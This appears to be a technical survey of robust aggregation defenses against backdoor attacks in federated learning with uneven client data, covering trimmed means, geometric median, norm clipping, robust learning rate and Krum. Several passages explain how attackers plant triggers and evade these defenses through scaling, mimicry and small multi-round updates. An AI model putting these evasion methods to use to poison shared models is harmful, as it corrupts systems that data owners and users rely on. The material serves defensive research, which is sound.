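# Robust aggregation against backdoors in federated learning when clients hold different data

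## Federated learning, backdoors and uneven client data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, where a keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type. That text can include passwords, and they thought it preferable never to log it in a data center.

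The same arrangement prevents the server from checking the clients' work. A few malicious clients can train on doctored examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden misbehavior that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. One family of defenses, robust aggregation, changes how the server combines updates to limit the damage from a few bad ones. Most of these defenses rely on honest clients sending similar updates, but their updates differ when they hold different kinds of data.

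### One round of training

In each round of training, the server picks a random subset of the clients, perhaps 10 out of 100, and sends them the current model. Each chosen client makes a few passes over its own examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps to lower the model's error on those examples. It then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with and sends the difference to the server. The server combines the differences into one change to the shared model, using a formula called the aggregation rule, and the next round starts from the updated model.

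The undefended baseline among these rules is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In its original form it gives more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the shared model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the chosen clients, $n_k$ for the number of examples client $k$ holds and $\Delta_k$ for its update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, an early and much-used paper on these attacks, counted every client equally instead. With $m$ chosen clients, the unweighted form is

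$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{m} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

where $\eta$, the server's learning rate, sets how far the shared model moves each round. At $\eta = 1$ the new model is exactly the average of the clients' models.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks and defenses, that the unweighted form has a security advantage because clients can exaggerate the size of their datasets. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 images, so that weighted averaging gives them weights of 10, 30 and 60 percent. If the smallest client claims 6,000 images, its weight rises to 87 percent. Papers differ on which version they call FedAvg, so the FedAvg rows in two papers may not describe the same baseline.

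McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own small sample. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg benefits from this because every client in a round starts from the same model.

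Averaging gets harder when the clients' data differ. If the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), every client's examples come from the same distribution. If they are non-IID, the distributions or the amounts vary from client to client. Each client's training then pulls the model toward whatever suits that client, and Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, explain that the average of several such models can be far from the parameters that would suit the combined data. This can slow training even without an attacker. In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments, a network needed 20 rounds to reach 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits when 100 clients held IID data, and 229 rounds when most clients held only two of the ten digits.

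Uneven client data can reduce accuracy as well as slow training. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, over 100 clients and varied how uneven the split was. With five clients per round, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35 percent on highly uneven splits, against 86 percent for centralized training. Adding momentum at the server, which accumulates past updates to damp swings between rounds, kept accuracy above 75 percent in the same setting. Uneven data alone is therefore fairly tractable, at least when every client is honest.

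### What a backdoor does

In an example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker wants a model that classifies photographs of cars, birds, ships and other objects to label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The attacker's clients train on striped cars labeled "bird", mixed with ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. If the attack works, the shared model still recognizes plain cars, birds and ships as well as before, but the stripe, called the trigger, makes it label a car as a bird.

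The stripe is part of the scene, so nobody has to alter the photograph later. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor. A pixel-pattern backdoor responds to a small patch of altered pixels that the attacker must add to each image at test time. An attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign cannot access the images from the cars' cameras, so the trigger must be something that occurs in the world.

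Other attackers only want to ruin the model. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, a survey by Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), calls these attacks untargeted or Byzantine and counts backdoors as targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds by lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a server can notice it by testing each new model on them, but a backdoored model passes that test. For the same reason, a guarantee against Byzantine clients may not help much against backdoors. A Byzantine-robust rule comes with a proof that training converges even when some clients send arbitrary updates, but a model can converge with a backdoor in it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object on these grounds that convergence is a different property from integrity.

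The usual threat model gives the attacker full control of a few clients, including their data, their training procedure and whatever they send, but no control over the server or honest clients. The attacker fraction is the share of clients that are malicious, and $f$ denotes the assumed number of malicious clients, which is an input to the aggregation rule. In experiments, the fraction ranges from below 1 percent in some of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests to 30 percent, the default in *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of defenses under non-IID data.

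Dao and colleagues also assume that the server can read every client's update, as any defense that compares clients one by one must. This assumption fails in some federated systems, which use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the combined update without seeing any individual one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2018 that secure aggregation rules out looking for suspicious updates at all.

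### The attacks that benchmarks use

In the simplest attack, all malicious clients train with the same trigger, such as a small white patch, in every round. A distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger so that each malicious client trains with one fragment, and no single update reflects the whole trigger. The attacker presents the complete trigger only at test time.

*XMAM* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoored updates, describes edge-case backdoors, in which the attacker changes the labels of inputs that clients' datasets rarely contain instead of adding an artificial pattern. Honest clients hold few or no such inputs, so their training does little to correct the wrong answers. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, these backdoors generally lasted longer than fixed-pattern ones, though the result depended on the dataset.

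The strongest attacks optimize the trigger. The attacker tunes the pattern against the current shared model so that it already resembles what the model associates with the target class, and the malicious clients share the tuned pattern. Dao and colleagues found that one optimized trigger succeeded on up to 60 percent of CIFAR-10 test images before any client had sent a poisoned update, so part of its measured success did not come from a planted backdoor.

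Attacks also differ in timing. In a single-shot attack, the malicious clients take part in one round, usually late in training, and scale up their updates so that averaging doesn't cancel them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement, because the attacker's model more or less replaces the shared one. In their word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, model replacement needed 8 compromised participants for the backdoor to work half the time, while data poisoning needed 400. In a multi-shot attack, the malicious clients send smaller updates over many rounds, and the backdoor builds up gradually.

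A small malicious update is harder to spot than a magnified one because it can pass for ordinary variation. But honest training counteracts it in every round, and the model may forget the backdoor once the attack stops. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats gradual poisoning as the more realistic threat, on the grounds that it requires no special access to the training process. Dao and colleagues also focus mainly on multi-shot attacks. In their setup, the server chooses clients at random, so attackers cannot count on being picked together.

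### How client data differ

Most experiments use one or more of three kinds of uneven client data. Under label skew, the mix of classes $P(y)$ varies between clients. For example, a hospital that specializes in one disease has records dominated by that disease, and countries in the Southern Hemisphere may see more skin cancer than those in the north. Under feature skew, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ varies, as when two people write the same word in different handwriting. Under quantity skew, clients hold different amounts of data with the same joint distribution $P(x, y)$, such as a large bank and a small one with similar customers. Real clients usually have a mix of all three. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) found that research concentrates on label skew, perhaps at the expense of other important kinds.

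Real client data are hard to get, for the same privacy reasons that motivate federated learning, so experimenters usually divide a public dataset unevenly among clients. Li and colleagues defend this practice because it lets them control the degree of skew and the number of clients, though they concede that an artificial split may miss the complexity of real data. One method gives each client a fixed number of classes, as in McMahan and colleagues' two-digit split, which they called pathological.

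The more common method uses the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose every draw is a list of proportions that add up to one. For each client the experimenter draws a list of class proportions,

$$q_k \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha, \ldots, \alpha),$$

with one $\alpha$ for each class, and fills the client's dataset to match. Alpha controls the unevenness. As it approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class; as it grows very large, all clients approach the same even mix.

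The counts below are invented but typical of such draws. Each client holds 500 images from five classes, so an even split would give it 100 of each. The last column adds up the absolute differences between the client's class proportions and the even ones. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) averages this distance over clients to measure unevenness. The distance is 0 for an even mix and 1.6 for a client with only one of the five classes.

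| Alpha | Client | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Dog | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 488 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 331 | 166 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | C | 0 | 441 | 1 | 0 | 58 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | A | 262 | 31 | 8 | 174 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | B | 4 | 318 | 97 | 0 | 81 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | C | 66 | 12 | 205 | 43 | 174 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | A | 183 | 52 | 121 | 17 | 127 | 0.52 |
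| 1.0 | B | 29 | 236 | 88 | 141 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | C | 95 | 38 | 11 | 284 | 72 | 0.74 |

At alpha 0.1, client A's data is almost all planes, so honest training on it will push the model toward answering "plane" to nearly everything. At 0.5, most clients have one or two dominant classes and few examples of the others. Even 1.0 is far from IID, because every possible mix is equally likely and lopsided clients remain common.

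Two papers that report the same alpha may still have split the data differently. Ye and colleagues make one Dirichlet draw per class to decide what share of its images goes to each client, and *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) gives the same procedure. The clients' totals also vary under this procedure, so it produces some quantity skew along with the label skew. Hsu and colleagues make one draw per client, after multiplying alpha by the overall class proportions. Taken literally, their formula with ten equally common classes makes an alpha of 1.0 equivalent to 0.1 in the table above.

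Papers differ in the adjectives they use as well as the formulas. Ye and colleagues call 0.1 highly uneven and 0.5 moderate, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, calls 0.5 severe.

Some datasets divide naturally among clients. The best known is FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in which each writer is a client. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 805,263 images in 62 classes, and Dao and colleagues' version has 3,550 writers. Writers differ in their handwriting and in how many images they contribute, so FEMNIST combines feature skew with quantity skew. Other examples are tweets grouped by user, Reddit posts grouped by author, and the LOAN dataset of loan applications, which Ye and colleagues divide by US state.

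### How researchers score attacks and defenses

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns the attacker's chosen label. Ye and colleagues call this backdoor accuracy. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The two measures need to be read together, since a defense that wrecks the model can also drive the ASR to zero. Ye and colleagues count a defense as successful if it brings the ASR below 20 percent and lowers main-task accuracy by no more than 3 percent.

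The ASR changes from round to round, so the result depends on when it is measured. Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of the attack and record its highest value in any round. To measure how long a backdoor lasts, they count how many rounds the ASR stays above 50 percent after the attack ends.

Defenses that filter out suspicious updates should also be evaluated on how accurately they flag malicious clients. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious clients that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious. Suppose 20 clients take part in a round, 5 of them malicious, and a filter flags 6 clients, of whom 4 are malicious. Its true positive rate is 4/5, or 80 percent, its false positive rate is 2/15, or about 13 percent, and its precision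 is 4/6, or about 67 percent.

Precision depends heavily on how many attackers there are. With 100 clients, 5 of them attackers, the same filter at the same two rates flags 4 attackers and about 13 honest clients, so its precision drops to roughly 24 percent. Papers also compute these scores over different rounds. Ye and colleagues average over all rounds and report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. Dao and colleagues compute precision and recall from rounds with attackers and the false positive rate from rounds without any.

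False positives are the main problem when clients' data differ. The server has little information beyond the updates, and an update can look unusual because a client planted a backdoor or because an honest client has unusual data, such as a hospital that mostly sees one rare disease. Ye and colleagues report that an honest model trained on a few classes tends to give its most common label to everything, much as a backdoored model leans toward the attacker's label. If every honest client holds a single class, they observe, honest and malicious clients behave alike, since both assign one particular label to the examples they have. The server may therefore exclude the hospital if it discards unusual updates, or admit a backdoor if it accepts them.

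## Limiting how much any one client can change the model

A server can limit each client's effect on the shared model by applying the same formula to every update, without judging the clients.

The main advantage of these rules is that the server needs little information. It doesn't have to recognize backdoored updates or have clean data to compare updates with, and some of the rules don't even need an estimate of the attacker fraction. Mistakes also do less harm than they would with a filter, because an honest client that hits the limit still takes part in that round and later ones. Unlike filters, some of these rules can run under secure aggregation.

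The limit is the weak point of each rule because it is based on what honest clients normally send, which is harder to determine when clients hold different data.

### The median and the trimmed mean

An update contains one number for every parameter of the model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two rules that treat each parameter separately. For each one, the server sorts the values that the clients sent. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean drops a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest:

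$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

Here $g_j$ is the combined value for parameter $j$, $m$ is the number of clients and $U_j$ is the set of values left after trimming. Under a plain average, one client can move a parameter any distance by sending a large enough value. Under either of these rules, that value has no more effect than any other value at the same end of the list.

The trimmed mean needs an upper bound on the number of attackers, since $\beta$ must be at least as large as the attacker fraction. With 20 clients and up to 3 attackers, the server has to drop 3 values from each end. Overestimating the number of attackers is safe, but the server discards more honest values and the guarantee gets looser. The median needs no such estimate, but attackers must still make up less than half of the clients.

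Yin and colleagues assume that all clients draw their examples from the same distribution. If each client holds $n$ examples and a fraction $a$ of the clients is malicious, the trimmed mean brings the parameters to within roughly

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

of their best values, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. This holds for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and for those losses no rule can do better. The median's error has an extra term of $1/n$, but it tolerates more irregular gradients.

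The $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the first term reflects how far one honest client's gradient typically is from the true one. When client data is IID, honest gradients get closer together as clients collect more data, so attackers can deviate less without standing out. With non-IID data, some spread between honest clients remains however much data they have. For example, a hospital that mostly sees one disease won't come to resemble other hospitals by treating more of the same patients.

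In an invented example, ten clients each report a value for one parameter. Eight honest clients with similar data send −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The ninth client is also honest, but it is a minority client with the only examples for which this parameter matters, and it sends 0.60. The tenth is malicious and sends −0.70. The average over the nine honest clients is 0.071. If the server trims one value from each end, it removes both the attacker's value and the minority client's, and the remaining values average 0.005. The median is also 0.005. The minority client's values may survive on other parameters, but under both rules its contribution is lost on the parameter for which only it has relevant examples.

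Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, split randomly and equally among the machines. The malicious machines trained on flipped labels, with each digit $y$ relabeled as $9-y$. With 40 machines, 5 percent of them malicious, a simple linear classifier reached 76.8 percent accuracy with plain averaging, 87.2 with the median and 86.9 with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0 without an attack. With ten machines, one of them malicious, a small neural network reached 77.3 percent with plain averaging, 87.4 with the median and 90.7 with the trimmed mean, compared with 94.3 without an attack. These results are good, but they come from an untargeted attack on IID data and don't bear directly on backdoors.

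In large models, small errors on many parameters can add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the favorable rate depends on strong assumptions about the shape of the gradient distribution. If one assumes only that the gradients' covariance is bounded, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a network with a million parameters. The best robust estimators avoid that growth.

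A backdoor can exploit small errors too. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens to the median. Once a model is mostly trained, honest clients send values close to zero for many parameters, and random variation between batches of data can flip the sign of some. Suppose 11 clients send updates for a parameter that honest training would increase slightly. Two malicious clients send negative values, and noise makes four of the nine honest values negative. Six of the 11 values are then negative, so the median is too. It is still close to the true value, as robust statistics guarantees, but it moves the parameter in the attacker's direction.

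*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) reports mixed results for the median against backdoors. With a small plus sign as the trigger, the attack success rate against the median was 100 percent on evenly split images of clothing. On handwritten digits divided by writer, it was 82.3 percent, compared with 99.3 percent for FedAvg. With a copyright logo as the trigger, the median combined with a limit on update size reduced the rate to 0.1 percent on the digits, with 96.5 percent main-task accuracy. How well the median works seems to depend a lot on the trigger.

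### The geometric median

Sorting each parameter separately ignores how the parameters of one update belong together. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, instead treat each client's model as a single point in space and look for the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\min_z \sum_k p_k \,\|z - w_k\|$$

Here $w_k$ is client $k$'s model after local training and $p_k$ is its share of the round's examples. The solution is the geometric median, and the method is called robust federated aggregation (RFA). An ordinary average minimizes squared distances, so a model ten times as far away pulls the result ten times as hard. With unsquared distances, two clients with equal shares pull equally hard however far away they are.

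RFA finds this point by repeated averaging. The server sends out a guess $z$, and each client computes a weight

$$\beta_k = \frac{p_k}{\max(\nu, \|z - w_k\|)},$$

where $\nu$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average of the client models with these weights becomes the next guess. Pillutla and colleagues found that three passes were enough in practice, so a round costs about three times as much communication as under FedAvg. Each pass uses only an average, so RFA can run under secure aggregation.

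RFA combines client updates with a geometric median, which tolerates corrupted clients with up to half of the total weight. The server doesn't need to estimate the fraction of attackers. But RFA weights clients by dataset size, so a client that exaggerates its dataset could hold more than half of the weight by itself.

RFA also relies on every client, including malicious ones, to compute its weight $\beta_k$ correctly. Pillutla and colleagues do not consider attackers who cheat at this step, because no rule built only from secure averages can withstand them. Researchers normally assume that backdoor attackers can cheat this way, so the server would have to see the individual models and compute the geometric median itself, which gives up the privacy advantage.

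How uneven data weakens the guarantee is visible in the bound that Pillutla and colleagues prove for a single round. If $\rho$ is the corrupted clients' share of the weight and the server computes the geometric median exactly, then

$$F(z) - F(w^*) \le \frac{4L}{(1-2\rho)^2}\, \max_{k \text{ honest}} \|w_k - w^*\|^2$$

where $F$ is the loss over all clients' data, $w^*$ the parameters that minimize it and $L$ a constant for how sharply the loss curves. The maximum makes the guarantee only as good as the honest client whose model lies farthest from the best shared one, and under uneven data that will usually be a minority client. Attackers multiply the damage. The factor $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ is 4 when they hold a quarter of the weight and 25 when they hold 40 percent. The proof that training converges covers only clients with identical data distributions, and only a linear model with squared error.

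The experiments used naturally uneven data. The tasks were recognizing characters from EMNIST, the handwriting collection behind FEMNIST, with 1,000 writers as clients, and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with 628 roles as clients. When the corrupted clients trained on inverted images or reversed text, RFA beat FedAvg on a linear model, but the two performed similarly on both neural networks. When the corrupted clients sent models designed to reverse the average, FedAvg diverged in nearly every setting, while RFA kept converging. None of these attacks was a backdoor, so the experiments support RFA as protection against faults and sabotage more than against hidden triggers.

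### Clipping updates and adding noise

The simplest cap limits the overall size of each update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, start from the magnified updates of model replacement, where an attacker among 30 clients with equal amounts of data has to multiply its update by about 30. The server can respond by shrinking any update whose norm (its length as a vector) exceeds a bound $M$:

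$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|_2 / M)}$$

With $M = 3$, clipping halves an update of norm 6 and leaves an update of norm 2 unchanged. The server then averages the clipped updates and can also add a little Gaussian noise to every parameter, which blurs small planted changes. This combination of clipping and noise comes from differential privacy, which uses it to hide any one participant's contribution. Sun and colleagues call their version "weak" because it uses much less noise than privacy would require.

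"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" tested norm clipping on digits from 3,383 EMNIST writers with roughly 100 images each, and 30 writers took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by certain writers as 1s. In the main clipping tests, one attacker took part in every round, knew the norm bound and trained its update to stay within the bound even after being magnified. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 largely stopped the attack and barely affected main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding noise with $\sigma = 0.025$ weakened the backdoor further with little loss of accuracy. Attacks also did much worse when fewer than 1 percent of the clients were malicious.

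Clipping assumes that honest updates fit under the bound. A client with unusual data probably sends larger updates, so a tight bound is likely to affect it first. Clipping preserves the direction of an update, so the client still influences every parameter, only more slowly. This makes clipping gentler on minority clients than trimming. The bound $M$ is hard to choose. Ozdayi and colleagues measured honest norms of about 6 on the clothing images and 1.5 to 2 on digits grouped by writer, so a bound that is loose for the digits would clip most honest updates on the clothing images. Sun and colleagues give no method for setting the bound or the noise.

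Results on other tasks were less reassuring. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a bound of 10 cut backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90 to 26 percent without hurting the model. With the same bound on Reddit comments, accuracy was still about 60 to 70 percent for three backdoors. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, backdoor accuracy was 43 percent with a bound of 15 and fell to 35 percent when noise was added.

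Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried clipping and noise in their word-prediction experiment. The backdoor stayed effective when the attacker controlled at least 5 percent of a round's participants, and settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs, also remained effective against clipping with weak noise.

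The names of these defenses can also be misleading. Dao and colleagues describe the weak-noise defense in their benchmark as clipping the norm of the shared model after aggregation, whereas the formula above clips each client's update before aggregation. The two methods can behave differently because limiting the norm of the shared model doesn't limit what one client contributes.

### Reversing the step where clients disagree

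The robust learning rate (RLR) of Ozdayi and colleagues ignores the size of updates when it decides whom to follow and counts only their signs. For each parameter $j$, the server takes the number of clients that want to increase it, subtracts the number that want to decrease it and compares the result with a threshold $\theta$:

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_{k} \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

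The server then multiplies the averaged update for that parameter by $\eta_j$. It takes the normal step where enough clients agree, and a step of the same size in the opposite direction where they don't. With 40 clients and a threshold of 8, a 24–16 split leads to the normal step and a 23–17 split leads to the reversed one.

The defense assumes that attackers and honest clients want to move at least some parameters in different directions. When a parameter matters mostly to the backdoor, a few attackers cause most of its movement but cast only a few votes, so the reversal pushes the model away from where they want it. The threshold has to exceed the number of attackers in the round, so the server again needs an upper bound on that number.

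Most of RLR's protection seems to come from the reversal. Plain sign voting, in which the server always follows the majority on each parameter, left the attack success rate at 100 percent on the clothing images and 99.8 percent on the digits. The table shows RLR's results when a tenth of the clients were malicious and the trigger was a plus sign.

| Data | Split | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, RLR | Accuracy, FedAvg | Accuracy, RLR |
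|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Even | 100% | 0% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Even | 88.6% | 9.0% | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| EMNIST digits | By writer | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 95.2% |

Without any attack, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's label to 6.6 percent of the triggered images, so 9.0 percent is close to the rate with no backdoor. Ozdayi and colleagues report similar protection on CIFAR-10 against a distributed backdoor attack by four clients.

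The loss of accuracy was largest on the only uneven split, at 3.3 points. The datasets and numbers of clients also differ between rows and may explain part of that loss, but the mechanism suggests that uneven data should reduce accuracy somewhat. In each round on the digits, about 33 writers took part, around three of them malicious, and the threshold was 7. At least 20 of the 33 clients therefore had to agree on the sign of a parameter's update, or the server would reverse it. If honest clients were so divided that every sign was equally likely to be positive or negative, the server would reverse the update about 70 percent of the time. It would then move the parameter against the average of honest updates, whereas FedAvg would have followed that average.

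The convergence proof for RLR assumes that the chance of missing the threshold stays below 25 percent for every parameter in every round. Dividing the data by writer is probably a milder test of that assumption than a Dirichlet split at alpha 0.1. Ozdayi and colleagues left the effect of RLR under other non-IID splits to future work.

Their additional experiments show how sensitive the results are to the threshold. Because RLR slows training, they tried switching it on only once the model was nearly finished. On the clothing images, this completely removed an established backdoor, with accuracy at 93.1 percent. On the digits, with the same threshold of 7, the attack success rate dropped from 99 to 2 percent but then climbed back to 45 percent by round 500. A threshold of 8 held it at 1.4 percent, but accuracy ended at 93.4 percent, about 5 points below the undefended model.

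When more of the clients are malicious, the threshold must be higher, which lowers accuracy further. With 40 percent of the clients malicious, RLR still eliminated the backdoor on evenly split clothing images, but accuracy fell to 82.5 percent. On the digits with 20 percent malicious, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 90.7 percent, even though the rule ran only near the end of training.

Wang and colleagues propose a milder version that sets the update to zero, instead of reversing it, for parameters with low sign agreement. An attacker can still send a huge value for a parameter where most signs match, so they apply a trimmed mean to the remaining parameters. Across tasks with phishing emails, CIFAR-10 and tweets, they report an average drop of 61.6 percent in attack success rate, with a 1.2 percent loss of accuracy. Leaving a parameter unchanged does less harm to honest clients who disagree than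 reversing its update, but a minority client still can't change a parameter without enough agreement from others.

### Small updates over many rounds

A cap applies to one round at a time. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with a cap of 3, one attacker among 30 clients could move the shared model by at most 3/30, or 0.1, per round. After 100 rounds in the same direction, that could add up to 10, five times the norm that most honest updates stayed below. The cap therefore limits how fast a backdoor can grow, but whether it keeps growing depends on how strongly honest training counteracts it.

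In that experiment, honest clients held correctly labeled 7s of the kind the attacker targeted, so their training worked directly against the backdoor. Honest training counteracts a pixel trigger much less, because no honest client has images with the trigger. The parameters that respond to the trigger hardly affect honest clients' losses, so honest updates do little to move those parameters back.

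Ozdayi and colleagues tested this kind of trigger with attackers who didn't magnify their updates. They set the clipping bound on the digits at 0.25, far below the honest norms of 1.5 to 2. After 500 rounds, the attack success rate was still 99.5 percent, and main-task accuracy had dropped from 98.5 to 96.7 percent. Tightening the bound couldn't help much because it shrank honest and malicious updates alike. If all updates end up the same length, attackers who make up a tenth of the clients still have a tenth of the total influence, which is enough to plant the backdoor in parameters that honest clients don't change.

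Noise worked better against some triggers than others. On the clothing images, with a bound of 6 and the strongest noise tested, the attack success rate dropped to about 20 percent for an Apple logo but only to 92 percent for the plus sign. Accuracy fell to around 85 percent with both triggers.

The same patience works against the other rules. Attackers can send values within the range of honest ones, where trimming won't remove them, and uneven data widens that range. Against RLR with 33 clients and a threshold of 7, three attackers can reach the threshold on any parameter that at least 17 of the 30 honest clients already push in the attackers' direction.

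Ozdayi and colleagues expect that an attacker who mimics honest clients will probably end up with a weaker backdoor. Wang and colleagues argue that mimicry doesn't have to weaken the backdoor much. Well-designed networks tend to have large flat regions around their best parameters, where a model can change considerably with little effect on its loss. A malicious client can therefore copy honest updates on most parameters and make its own changes only to the few that carry the backdoor.

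Wang and colleagues' own defense assumes that the attacker's preferred model lies outside the region spanned by the honest clients' individual best models. That region grows as honest data become more varied, and they don't claim that every model inside it is free of the backdoor.

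## Removing the updates that look most unusual

A cap leaves every attacker with some influence, which can add up to a backdoor over time. If the server can identify the malicious updates, it can leave them out of the average, and they do no harm however many rounds the attacker keeps trying. The server can also see which client sent each one, and can investigate that client or stop inviting it.

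The usual way to find malicious updates is to look for outliers. A client that trains on striped cars labeled "bird" is solving a slightly different problem from everyone else, so its update should point in a different direction or be unusually long. The server doesn't need clean data or knowledge of the trigger, because it only compares updates with one another. Defenders of this approach can also argue that when dozens of clients hold similar data, removing a few honest updates along with the bad ones barely changes the average. This argument is much weaker for a client whose data nobody else has.

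### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed the best-known filter, Krum, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They designed it for training one model across many machines, some of which might fail in arbitrary ways. The possible causes they list include stalled processes and biases in how the data samples are distributed among the machines. A machine with unrepresentative data therefore counts as faulty, which in federated learning would include a minority client.

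Two attackers working together can defeat a filter that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest clients all send 0 for some parameter and the first attacker sends 70. The second attacker sends about 11.7, the average of all seven values. Its squared distances to the others add up to about 4,083, compared with 5,036 for each honest client, so the server picks the second attacker's value.

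Krum avoids this by ignoring the most distant updates. From here on, $n$ is the number of clients taking part in a round. For each client $i$, the server finds the set $N_i$ of the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$ and computes a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

The server then uses the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example above, with $f = 2$, the server scores each update on its three nearest neighbors. The honest clients score 0 and the second attacker scores about 408.

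Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum is Byzantine-robust if $2f + 2 < n$, so with 20 clients it can handle up to 8 attackers. The proof also requires honest updates to be accurate enough. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between $g$ and one honest machine's estimate of it, the condition is

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}.$$

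With 20 clients and $f = 3$, $\eta$ is about 8, so the true gradient must be more than about eight times as long as the typical error in one client's gradient. With $f = 8$, the factor is about 28. Gradients shrink as training converges, so the condition eventually fails. The proof shows that training reaches a nearly flat region of the loss, where attackers can still bias the server's choice.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest meeting the condition with larger batches, since averaging over more examples reduces the error. This works if all honest estimates are drawn from one distribution, as they assume, but larger batches don't remove the spread that comes from clients holding different data.

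Using one update per round also wastes the work of every other honest client. Multi-Krum averages the $c$ updates with the lowest scores instead:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i \in M} \Delta_i$$

where $M$ is the set of those $c$ clients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note that practitioners often prefer it to Krum because it performs better. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report that accompanies a system called AggregaThor, puts its speed without attackers at $\sqrt{c/n}$ relative to plain averaging. With 20 clients, that is about 22 percent for Krum and 92 percent for Multi-Krum keeping 17.

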